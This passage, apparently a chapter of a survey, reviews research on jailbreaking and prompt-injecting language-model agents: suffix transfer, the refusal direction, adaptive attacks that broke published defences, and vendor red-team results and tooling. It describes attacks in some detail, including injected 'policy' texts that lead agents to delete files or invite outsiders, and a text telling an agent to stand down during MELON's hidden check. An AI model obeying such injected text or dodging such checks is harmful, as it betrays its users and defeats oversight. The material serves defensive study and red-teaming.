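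A suffix that looks like gibberish to people may have meaning for a model. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) examined this idea using triggers for GPT-2, a small early model. In the model's internal representation, the triggers were close to the harmful text that the search had used as its target, and to other text with a similar meaning. The paper's hypothesis is that the model responds to a trigger as if it were meaningful harmful text. If two models organise meaning in similar ways, they could represent the same string similarly, but the paper leaves transfer between models as an open problem.

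Zou and colleagues found that their suffixes worked better on GPT models than on Claude, and noted that Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. A model that imitates another may also inherit some of its weaknesses. This would help explain the success on GPT-3.5, and the stronger transfer within the Qwen family is consistent with it. But Meade and colleagues found that imitation copies refusals much better than resistance to suffixes, so two models can give similar answers and still differ in how vulnerable they are to suffixes.

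#### The refusal direction

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested a more specific explanation, which builds on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a model's internal activations largely controls refusal. Researchers find this direction, a vector v, by averaging the activations for a set of harmful requests and subtracting the average for a set of harmless ones. Adding v to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones.

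Let a be the activations for a request and a′ those for the same request with a suffix. Ball and colleagues define two measures of what the suffix changes:

- The suffix push is a·v − a′·v, which measures how far the suffix moves the activations away from refusal.
- The orthogonal shift is the size of the change that remains after removing everything along v. It measures movement in directions unrelated to refusal.

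An invented example with two dimensions shows the difference between the push and the orthogonal shift, though real activations have thousands. Suppose v points along the horizontal axis and has length 1. A request has activations (4, 1), and adding a suffix changes them to (1, 5). The push is 4 − 1 = 3 and the orthogonal shift is 5 − 1 = 4. Another suffix that produced (4, 5) would have the same orthogonal shift but no push, and the model would be as inclined to refuse as before.

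The researchers used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models, and tried every suffix on the other requests. In a statistical model that included the push, the orthogonal shift and the request's own closeness to refusal, a larger push was associated with more success on all four models. Increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by about 37 on Llama 2, with the other measures at their averages. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, which was positive on two models and negative on the other two. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the one the suffix was made for predicted very little.

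They then tested whether changing these measures would change the results. Adding a reward for push to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 raised the share of successful combinations from 1.38% to 2.14% of 40,000. A reward for orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%, but in a test of only 2,000 combinations, where successes rose from 29 to 53. Each increase is the best result from six settings, and stronger rewards made the attack worse than ordinary GCG. This supports the view that push helps cause success, though the improvements are small in absolute terms.

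Most of this evidence is about transfer between requests on the same model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes from Llama, the more resistant model, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama, much as human-written attacks on strong models transferred better in the Arena. Push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but too few suffixes worked from Qwen to Llama to find any pattern.

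The push explains what a successful suffix does inside one model better than why the same suffix would work on another. Measuring it also requires access to the model's activations, so an outsider can't measure it on GPT-5 or use it to choose the best suffix in advance.

Rajput and Subramanyam cite Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), who studied why some suffixes work for many requests. The suffixes that worked for the most requests had the strongest influence on the last positions of the chat template, just before the model's reply. Chat templates differ between models, which could be one obstacle to transfer. An injected string also usually has more text after it than a suffix typed by a user does.

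The refusal direction may also matter less for agents, because most injections are meant to trigger routine actions that the model would not refuse. The attacker instead has to get the model to abandon the user's task for the attacker's own. A suffix that transfers well as a jailbreak may therefore work poorly as an injection, though Ball and colleagues did not test injections.

### Getting closer to the closed model

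Attackers can rely less on transfer if a provider reveals something about the closed model. In *Fun-tuning* (2025), Labunets and colleagues used a provider's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train their own copy of a closed model on examples they upload. Such a service can report the training loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from those in the examples. If the customer makes the training steps extremely small, the model barely changes, so the reported loss is close to the original model's loss on those examples.

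An attacker can therefore upload candidate strings paired with the reply they should produce, keep the string with the lowest loss, and repeat. The attacker gets no gradients, but random swaps, which need only the loss, did about as well as gradient-guided ones in the experiments described earlier. A provider can hinder this method by hiding the loss, reporting it less precisely or forbidding very small training steps. Any of these would also inconvenience honest customers, who use the loss to check whether their training is working.

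Another option is to start from an open model closely related to the closed one. *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to attack Le Chat, Mistral's chat agent. Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models, so the strings only had to transfer within one model family, where Hofer and colleagues later found transfer to be strongest. The optimised text looked meaningless to a person but made the agent collect personal details from the conversation and send them out in an image URL. This was a direct injection, so the attacker had to persuade a user to paste the text into the chat.

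Unlike the other disclosed attacks on products, *Imprompter* did not use readable text, but it sent the data out the same way as EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, so a vendor can stop the theft by closing that channel. It is unclear whether *Fun-tuning* or *Imprompter* still works against the services they targeted, and success against an older service would be weak evidence about the models that have replaced it.

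## Tests of defended agents by outsiders and by developers

An attacker who can query a defended agent can keep rewriting the text until it gets past that agent's defence, without needing an attack that transfers from another model. This is called an adaptive attack. Most developers of defences tested against easier attacks, either a fixed list of known ones or a standard method such as GCG run without changes, and many reported attack success rates near zero.

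In October 2025, 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which they tested 12 of these defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers were outsiders to nearly all of the defences, although one researcher, Chawin Sitawarin, had helped to build StruQ, which they broke in every case they tried. AI companies that test their own agents report much lower attack success rates, often below 1%.

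### A loop with four steps

The researchers used four kinds of attack: gradients, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and people. All of them repeat the same loop:

1. Propose new attack texts.
2. Score them, usually by running them against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update the texts, or whatever produces them, and start again.

GCG fits this pattern because gradients propose its token swaps and the loss scores them. In each session of the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model wrote a text, received the defended system's response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each example and used the scores to adjust the model's weights, making it more likely to write texts like the successful ones. The attacking model had no safety training that might make it refuse, and the researchers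 gave it the methods section of the paper describing each defence.

The search attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks, without updating its weights. The model read a selection of earlier attempts, with the target's responses, and wrote new ones. Another model scored each attempt from 1 to 10, because a record of only success or failure could not have guided the search before its first success. The program also kept good attempts of different lengths and styles, so that it would not spend all its queries on one idea. It could send the target up to 800 queries per scenario.

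A reinforcement-learning attacker can exploit flaws in how its attacks are scored. One test of StruQ scored attacks by whether the model output a certain word, and the attacker learned to repeat the word many times, which made the model likely to echo it. This earned a high score but showed little about the defence, so the researchers checked all the attacks by hand.

The researchers used a gradient-based attack, GCG, against only one defence, RPO, which adds optimised text to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks. GCG succeeded 96% of the time, almost as often as reinforcement learning (98%). They ran no gradient attack on agents, although Hofer and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that gradient search did worst on AgentDojo. The researchers do call current gradient attacks unreliable, and generally recommend methods that work directly with text.

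### How the defences failed

For the agent tests, the researchers chose 80 pairs from AgentDojo, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. They compared their search with a fixed attack text that comes with the benchmark. The "tasks solved" column shows how useful the agent remained across the whole benchmark.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks solved | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: search |
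|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompting) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompting) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

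The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A developer who tested a new defence against that attack on GPT-5 Mini would therefore get a perfect score even if the defence did nothing.

#### Prompting

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model working on it. The search found attacks that got past it by presenting the harmful action as a step that the user's task required. One text described an access policy under which the agent had to invite a certain person to the company's Slack before it could post the user's message. Repeating the request doesn't help, because the agent is already working on the task and treats the invitation as part of it.

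Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers and tells the model to pay attention to the trusted part. The researchers report that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against prompting defences, while their search-based attack succeeded over 95% of the time. But the 1% comes from Spotlighting combined with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting gave little protection even against the easier fixed attack, lowering its success rate from 30% to 28%.

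The researchers conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, which is true of most models they tested but not of GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. They think more queries or several parallel searches would raise the rates on that model, which is plausible but untested.

#### Training

The *Claudini* algorithm also broke MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection. MetaSecAlign's developers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo. The algorithm's attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

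MetaSecAlign's training greatly reduced the success rate of a fixed attack text but barely reduced that of a search for new ones. In the researchers' own runs, the fixed attack succeeded 35% of the time on ordinary Llama and 5% on MetaSecAlign. The search succeeded 100% of the time on ordinary Llama and 96% on MetaSecAlign, though the median number of queries before its first success rose from 14 to 37.

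The researchers compare this to earlier work on image classifiers. Training a classifier on a fixed set of manipulated images gave it little protection against new manipulations. Classifiers became meaningfully resistant only when developers optimised new attacks against them throughout training, and only to the kinds of attack the developers had used.

#### Filters

Three of the four filters are classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. When the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and 90–94% of the time against the other three.

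One text that got past the Protect AI filter claimed that a new company policy required anyone rescheduling a meeting to log the change by deleting a tracking file. A filter that blocked this text would also block many real office rules, and the two strictest filters already interfere so much with legitimate work that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39% of the benchmark's tasks instead of 74%. PIGuard might no longer resist attacks if its developers adjusted it to let more legitimate text through.

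The search received the filter's decision and confidence score after every attempt, information that outsiders usually lack. A text is much easier to revise when the attacker knows it came close to passing. But human participants, who were not told that a defence might be present, also got past the filters many times. The researchers still recommend filters as one layer of defence, since they are easy to install and stop careless attacks.

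#### Hidden checks

MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the tool results and not from the user, so MELON reports an injection.

The search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacking model had no details of how the defence worked. By chance, it found texts that triggered the harmful call only when the agent was doing the user's real task. After the researchers gave the attacking model the details of MELON, it soon wrote texts that included an instruction to disregard the rest if the system was only summarising the file, and the success rate rose to 95%.

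MELON's check depends on the attacker not knowing about the second run. Security engineers normally assume that an attacker knows a system's design and lacks only its keys, and MELON's design is in a public paper. Data Sentinel, the other hidden check in the tests, prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably changed the model's task. The reinforcement-learning attack learned to write texts that let the model repeat the key but redefined its real task, for example by making a judgement about a review's tone count as a decision about spam.

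### People against search

The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants saw the user's task, the attacker's goal and the agent's actions, and could revise their text after each attempt. They did not know which model they were attacking.

In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attacked, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the participants, because a scenario usually had many of them, up to nearly 500, while the search ran once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

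Success rates per attempt were far lower. Against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, for instance, 0.2–0.3% of submissions worked, about the same as without the defence. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON, the rate was 0.4% with reasoning on, down from 11.1% without MELON.

Some of the other defences seemed to make attacks more successful. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 28.8% of the time without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it, and 9.3% of the time without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter that only blocks text can hardly make an attack more effective, so the likelier explanation is that different people, with different skill and numbers of attempts, attacked the two versions. Success rates per attempt in an open competition are therefore a poor measure of one defence's effect.

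### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

The researchers left out "plan-then-execute" defences, in which the agent decides on its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text, because the researchers' attacks would nearly always have failed against them. Their main example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Five of the researchers had also worked on CaMeL, so a test by someone else would be useful.

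In the earlier inbox example, the user asks for a summary, and the agent plans to fetch the messages, summarise them and show the result. The agent reads Bob's email, which orders it to forward everything, only once the plan is running. The email might still mislead the model that summarises it, but the plan contains no call to the forwarding tool, and nothing in the email can add one. Rewording the email doesn't help Bob, because the program enforces the plan regardless of the model's judgement.

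Unlike the defences above, this one can give a guarantee, much as parameterised queries do against SQL injection.

With these designs, the agent can no longer do tasks whose steps depend on what it reads. For instance, an agent fixing a program needs to read an error message before it can decide which file to open. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes the loss of usefulness as noticeable and says that these designs suit a limited set of tasks.

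A fixed plan also does not make the data safe. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the plan includes a payment, but a forged bill can still supply the wrong account number. A malicious email can also make a summary false without causing any tool call.

Information flow control can deal with some of this. Software labels each piece of data with its source, keeps the label as the data moves through the program, and applies rules before each call. Microsoft developed such a system, FIDES, which is meant to block indirect injection with certainty, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A rule might forbid sending money to an account number that came from an email. But that rule would also block payment of an honest bill that arrived by email, so either a person has to check the number and approve the exception, or a programmer has to keep a list of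 known suppliers.

Most of the 80 attack scenarios need a tool call that is not in the user's plan, so they would be of little use for testing these designs. The researchers suggest testing plan-then-execute designs only on tasks where the right steps depend partly on the data. Otherwise a design could score perfectly because the test includes none of the attacks it fails to block.

### Anthropic's tests of Claude

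Developers can test current models with all their safeguards, which outsiders often cannot do. Anthropic publishes the most detailed results. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 covers three kinds of agent, each tested with and without extra safeguards.

For coding and computer use, the attacker was Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers. It had 200 attempts per scenario. For browser use, Anthropic used attacks by professional red-teamers, with ten attempts per scenario. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with thinking on.

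| Agent | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with any success | Attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards for coding and computer use are probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. For browsers, Anthropic used what it calls auto mode, which adds a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call. In that mode, an attack has to get malicious text past the probes and a harmful action past the classifier. Anthropic's browser products always run with at least the probes, so the 3.70% describes the model alone, not the product.

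The successful attacks were concentrated in a few scenarios. In computer use, they all came from one scenario, where about 15 of 200 attempts worked. In the 11 browser scenarios where attacks succeeded, more than 40% of attempts worked. An attacker who happened on one of these scenarios would have a much better chance than the averages suggest.

A result of zero in the browser test also leaves some doubt, because the test can rule out a common weakness but not a rare one. If attacks could succeed in 2% of all similar situations, 129 randomly chosen scenarios would miss all of them about 7% of the time.

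#### Results that depend on the setting

Results for Anthropic's other models depend heavily on the kind of agent. These figures are for models with thinking turned on and no extra safeguards.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 of 40 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 9 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 8 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 71 of 129 |
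| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 of 40 | 7 of 14 | 81 of 129 |

Mythos 5 was one of the most resistant models in coding and ranked second to Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark described earlier, but browser attacks succeeded against it in more than half of the scenarios. A model's good score in one kind of agent is therefore weak evidence of its resistance in another. With Opus 4.8, thinking lowered the attacks' success rate per attempt from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in browsers.

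Test results depend on the attacker as well as the model, and the same kind of test can become harder over time. In February 2026, Anthropic reported no successes in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, according to VentureBeat. Five months later, Shade succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. The newer model may be worse at resisting attacks, but a stronger attacker or harder scenarios are more likely explanations.

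The trend is clearer in computer use. Within 200 attempts, the attacker broke Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which would be 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. For Opus 4.8, the counts were 7 without safeguards and 8 with them, and for Opus 5 the count was 1 either way. The safeguards therefore blocked some attempts against Opus 4.8 but did not reduce the number of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded.

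#### How adaptive the attackers were

Anthropic says its test conditions favour the attacker, who can practise on the scenarios and make many attempts. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated failures may get noticed.

The coding test was easy on Opus 5 in another way, because Shade learned its attacks on earlier models before using them on Opus 5. Attacks in the Arena seldom worked on models more resistant than the one they were developed against, so an attacker trained directly on Opus 5 would probably have a success rate above 0.56%.

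The browser attacks may also be older than Opus 5. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports results from May 2026 with the same number of environments (129) and the same rate for Opus 4.8 before safeguards (31.5%) that Anthropic published again in July. This suggests that Anthropic did not have the attacks rewritten for Opus 5. With safeguards, the rate fell from 0.5% in May to 0.08% (one successful attempt) under auto mode in July.

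Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), states that the model resists injection better than Opus 5 but omits the warning.

### OpenAI's automated attackers

OpenAI has put more emphasis on building attackers. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one for Atlas, a browser in which an agent can click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent. Before choosing its final text, the attacker could try drafts in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. If a draft failed because the agent noticed an odd phrase, the attacker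 could remove that phrase from the next version.

The attacker learned to lead the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps. In one case, it placed an email in the user's inbox containing an instruction to send a resignation letter. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users, along with stronger safeguards. It gave no attack success rate from before or after, so outsiders can't judge the improvement. The company says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need.

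OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker and includes figures. GPT-Red and a varied group of defending models trained against each other simultaneously. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their own task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI says the training took as much computation as some of its largest training runs of this type.

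OpenAI tested GPT-Red and human red-teamers against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the Arena. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%. This reverses the result of the October 2025 competition, where people collectively beat the search, but OpenAI doesn't say how many people took part or how many attempts each side had.

GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy, where it could see the agent's tool calls, and then attacked the real one. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. Outsiders can practise the same way on any product they can imitate, which weakens the argument that a lack of access holds real attackers back.

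#### What the 0.05% measures

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on 0.05% of what OpenAI calls GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Attacks whose text imitates the model's own reasoning succeeded over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and now succeed less than 10% of the time. Participants in the Arena used the same idea.

OpenAI's 0.05% figure covers only direct attacks. For indirect injection through developer tools and web pages, OpenAI reports more than 97% accuracy on several benchmarks, which could mean a failure rate of up to 3%. Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 3.1% per attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark, about 60 times OpenAI's figure for direct attacks. Anthropic is a competitor and the tests differ, but a gap is to be expected because OpenAI's direct attacks came from the attacker the model was trained against, while the Gray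 Swan attacks came from outsiders.

This method is closer than MetaSecAlign's to what worked for image classifiers, because the attacks kept improving during GPT-Red's training. But GPT-Red had finished training before OpenAI used it on GPT-5.6. It can still revise a text after seeing a response, though it learned its general strategies against older defenders. Training a new attacker from the start against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

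OpenAI's tests of released models are less detailed. VentureBeat notes that the system card for GPT-5.5 covered injection only through connections to outside services, and only with known attacks. MetaSecAlign had looked safe under the same conditions.

### Why the published rates differ so much

Much of the gap between success rates of 90% and a few per cent comes from what researchers count. In Anthropic's coding test, 17.44% of attempts on Opus 4.8 without thinking succeeded, but in 38 of the 40 scenarios (95%), at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded. The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* also counted a scenario as broken if any of up to 800 queries worked, while developers often lead with the rate per attempt. Developers' tests can also produce high rates when they allow many tries. The Decoder reported that attack success rates against competitors' models reached 92% on the Gray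 Swan benchmark in Anthropic's results for Opus 4.5.

*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated attacker on 21 Arena scenarios with about ten queries each. At least one query succeeded in 76.2% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 61.9% on GPT-5.1 and 42.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the Arena itself, people made Sonnet 4.5 take the harmful action in about 3% of attempts, whether or not it concealed this. At that rate, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 26% of the time, so the number of attempts doesn't fully explain the 42.9%. The attacker's skill probably explains most of the difference, although with 21 scenarios some of it could be chance.

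The results also depend on the model. The outsiders in both studies attacked models from 2025 or earlier. On the weakest of these, the search needed only 13 or 14 queries for its first success, so nearly all the protection had to come from the defence. GPT-5 Mini resisted attacks better than the other models, both with no defence and with almost every defence tested. Anthropic's tests show large improvements since then. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 alone, the number of broken browser scenarios fell from 81 to 11.

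The definition of success has a smaller effect. An attack found by the search counted as a success if it triggered the attacker's action, even if the agent then abandoned the user's task. Participants in the accompanying competition had to trigger the action and still have the agent complete the user's task, because a user who gets no answer may start looking for the cause. The Arena's rule about concealment was stricter still, and roughly halved the attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

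The remaining difference between the tests is how closely the attacks were adapted to their targets. The October 2025 researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, using details of its design where necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI obtained their lowest figures with attackers that had learned mainly on earlier models. Neither the October 2025 search nor that of Wang and colleagues has been tried on Opus 5 under auto mode or GPT-5.6 Sol with several hundred queries per scenario and knowledge of the safeguards. The developers' figures therefore show that current models resist these attackers well, but not how well they would resist attacks tuned to their own safeguards.

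## The skills a red team needs

A company that wants to know how well its agent withstands attacks tuned to its own safeguards needs people who can write such attacks. Microsoft's AI red team, set up in 2018, had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents eight lessons from this work, one of which is that nobody has to compute gradients to break an AI system. In the team's experience, simple techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. Gradient methods need a lot of computation and usually full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. The most effective attacks often combined weaknesses in several parts of a product, of which the model is only one.

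In one operation, a red team used injections in a low-resource language (one with little training text) to find out which internal Python functions an application had. An indirect injection then made the model write a script that ran those functions to extract users' private data. The testers wrote the injections by hand. A gradient search might have improved the wording, but it would not have identified which functions to look for.

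Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how often they tried both kinds of attack on the same product, so this lesson is a professional judgement, not a measurement. They support it with *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), in which Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found none that involved gradients. Apruzzese's team also examined web pages from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 pages. Those that seemed designed to fool it used old tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

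This evidence is incomplete because the researchers saw only pages that the detector was unsure about. A page built with gradients might have fooled it completely and never reached them. When discussing whether real attackers compute gradients, they concede in their slides that "we cannot prove it (yet)". The data are also older than LLM agents. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for software that detects network intrusions, but cites Apruzzese and colleagues for it, so it isn't independent support. The disclosed attacks on commercial products are better evidence about agents, and nearly all of them used readable text.

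Both groups explain attackers' habits by saying that attackers choose the easiest method that works, and in January 2025 Bullwinkel and colleagues considered most models easy to jailbreak. If that is the reason, attackers' habits could change as models become more resistant. The next easiest method is probably an automated language search, though, since it needs no access to the weights.

### Tracing who can write to the context

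Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start from the harm an attacker could cause and work backwards to the ways of causing it. For an agent, each of those ways begins with text that someone else can write. Testers therefore need to list everything that enters the context and find out who can write each item, including people the product's designers hadn't considered. Most of the disclosed attacks depended on finding an item that such people could write, such as the description field of a public sales form or the title of a pull request. Finding it required knowledge of the product but not of how the model was trained.

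Microsoft's team describes each finding under five headings: the system, the actor, the techniques used, the weakness and the impact. In their example, the system is an assistant that summarises email, and the actor is a scammer who emails it a hidden instruction to show the user a malicious link. The weakness is the model's poor separation of instructions from data, and the impact depends on what the link does. To name the actor, a tester has to say who could carry out the attack in practice. The actor can also be someone who means no harm. A colleague's honest request to forward a document could lead an assistant to send it to the wrong person, and a team that looks only for attackers would miss this.

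A red team that knows what a model can do has fewer techniques to try. Larger models can often read instructions in base64, which writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, while smaller ones may not understand it at all. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it a waste of effort to test a small model with such encodings.

### Ordinary application security

In one of Microsoft's case studies, the team found a flaw in an AI video-processing service without using a prompt. The service ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. By uploading a specially made file, an attacker could make the server send requests to internal addresses that outsiders cannot reach. This flaw is called server-side request forgery, and the SearchLeak attack on Copilot also used it. The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an environment without network access.

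Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe a fault in how GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot sent their answers, which no change to the models' training could have fixed. Weiss and colleagues found that an eavesdropper could see the length of each token despite the encryption and use the lengths to reconstruct the text.

For agents, this skill means finding out whose account a tool call runs under, whether the server checks the user's rights on every call, and where data can leave the system. A tester can get definite answers to these questions, for example by calling a forwarding tool without the model to see whether the server accepts an outside address. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend assuming that a model which reads untrusted text can produce any output, including any private information it was given. Under this assumption, the tester asks what the worst possible tool call would do, and the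 answer stays the same when the company replaces the model.

### Writing text that fits the task

In experiments by Hofer and colleagues, the attack texts that worked on GPT-5 looked like part of the bill or calendar the agent was already handling. To write one, a red team needs to know what such a document normally contains. Someone who processes invoices all day knows how a supplier announces a new bank account and which details would look odd.

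Apruzzese and colleagues found the same advantage in a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector that the contestants could only query. The first-placed team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit, while the third-placed team was the first. The winners may therefore have spent more time to use fewer queries, which a ranking by queries doesn't show.

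A red team can borrow this knowledge from specialists. Microsoft's testers called them in when they could not judge an output, and the same people could help write the attack. The team should also write the attack in the language that the agent's users work in. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals carried over surprisingly well from English to the other three languages, although the safety training was only in English. This does little to protect an agent, because most injections are requests for routine actions that a model would not refuse in any language.

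Writing attack prompts involves much trial and error. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who attacked language models in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. One compared the work to "hacking at something with a machete". Others called it alchemy or spellcasting because they could not explain why a prompt worked. The interviewees took ideas from each other's published prompts and were careful to give credit. The paper counts this sharing among the five defining features of red teaming, and sorts the interviewees' methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. It also defines red teaming as manual, but that partly reflects the choice to study people who write prompts by hand.

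### Running automated attackers

Microsoft's red team had too many products to test by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free toolkit that generates prompts, runs attacks such as TAP and scores the answers. Automation also lets a team repeat an attack enough times to estimate how often it works, which matters because a model can respond differently to the same text each time.

Two systems from 2026, both built at universities, automate the testing of agents for injection. PIMiner is the attacker that Wang and colleagues tested on Arena scenarios in *Agent Against Agent*. It keeps a library of attack strategies as text files. Each file contains a template, examples, the kinds of task and model the strategy suits, and the conditions in which it fails. For each test case, one language model selects the relevant files. A second writes an attack, reads the agent's response and tries again, usually up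 to ten times. After all the cases are finished, a third model adds a file to the library for each new kind of attack that worked and narrows the stated scope of strategies that kept failing.

The researchers built the library on eight combinations of test set and target model, with 20 training cases in each. At ten attempts per case, that took at most 1,600 attempts, whereas attackers trained by reinforcement learning often need tens of thousands. On 30 new AgentDojo cases, PIMiner's success rate was 86.7% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so few cases, the true rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. PIMiner also learned after each attempt whether it had succeeded, which an outside attacker often can't find out.

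*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) describes TrajRed, an automatic method that learns from attacks that nearly work. If the attacker's goal takes four tool calls, most earlier methods record the same failure whether the agent makes none of them or three. TrajRed compares the agent's actions with a list of the required calls and uses the agent's progress to train the model that writes the attacks. In AgentDojo's Slack setting, it succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best other automatic method.

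Zhu and Yang used TrajRed's findings to build TrajGuard, a monitor that steps in when an agent's actions begin to resemble a known attack. It cut TrajRed's success rate to 0.0% without making the agent less useful. But TrajGuard had learned from TrajRed's attacks, so a team considering it should first run a search designed to get past it. Attack success rates near zero had also been reported for the defences that adaptive attacks broke in October 2025.

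A red team also needs someone to check the scores. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that a language model can reliably recognise hate speech but is less reliable in specialist fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. Zhu and Yang warn that a weak agent may get a low score, and so look safe, only because it can't complete the attacker's task.

### When machine-learning expertise pays

A company that runs an open model on its own servers can keep its prompts secret, but anyone can download the model's weights. An attacker can therefore run a gradient search on the same model, rather than develop an attack on a different model and rely on it to transfer. The red team needs someone who can run the same search and, when it fails, tell whether the model is resistant or the loss was badly chosen, as Pandya and colleagues did with SecAlign.

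If a filter's weights are public, an attacker can test texts on a private copy as often as they like, see every score, and send the company only those that pass, even if the agent's model is closed. The red team therefore has to search for texts that both pass the filter and get the agent to do what the attacker wants.

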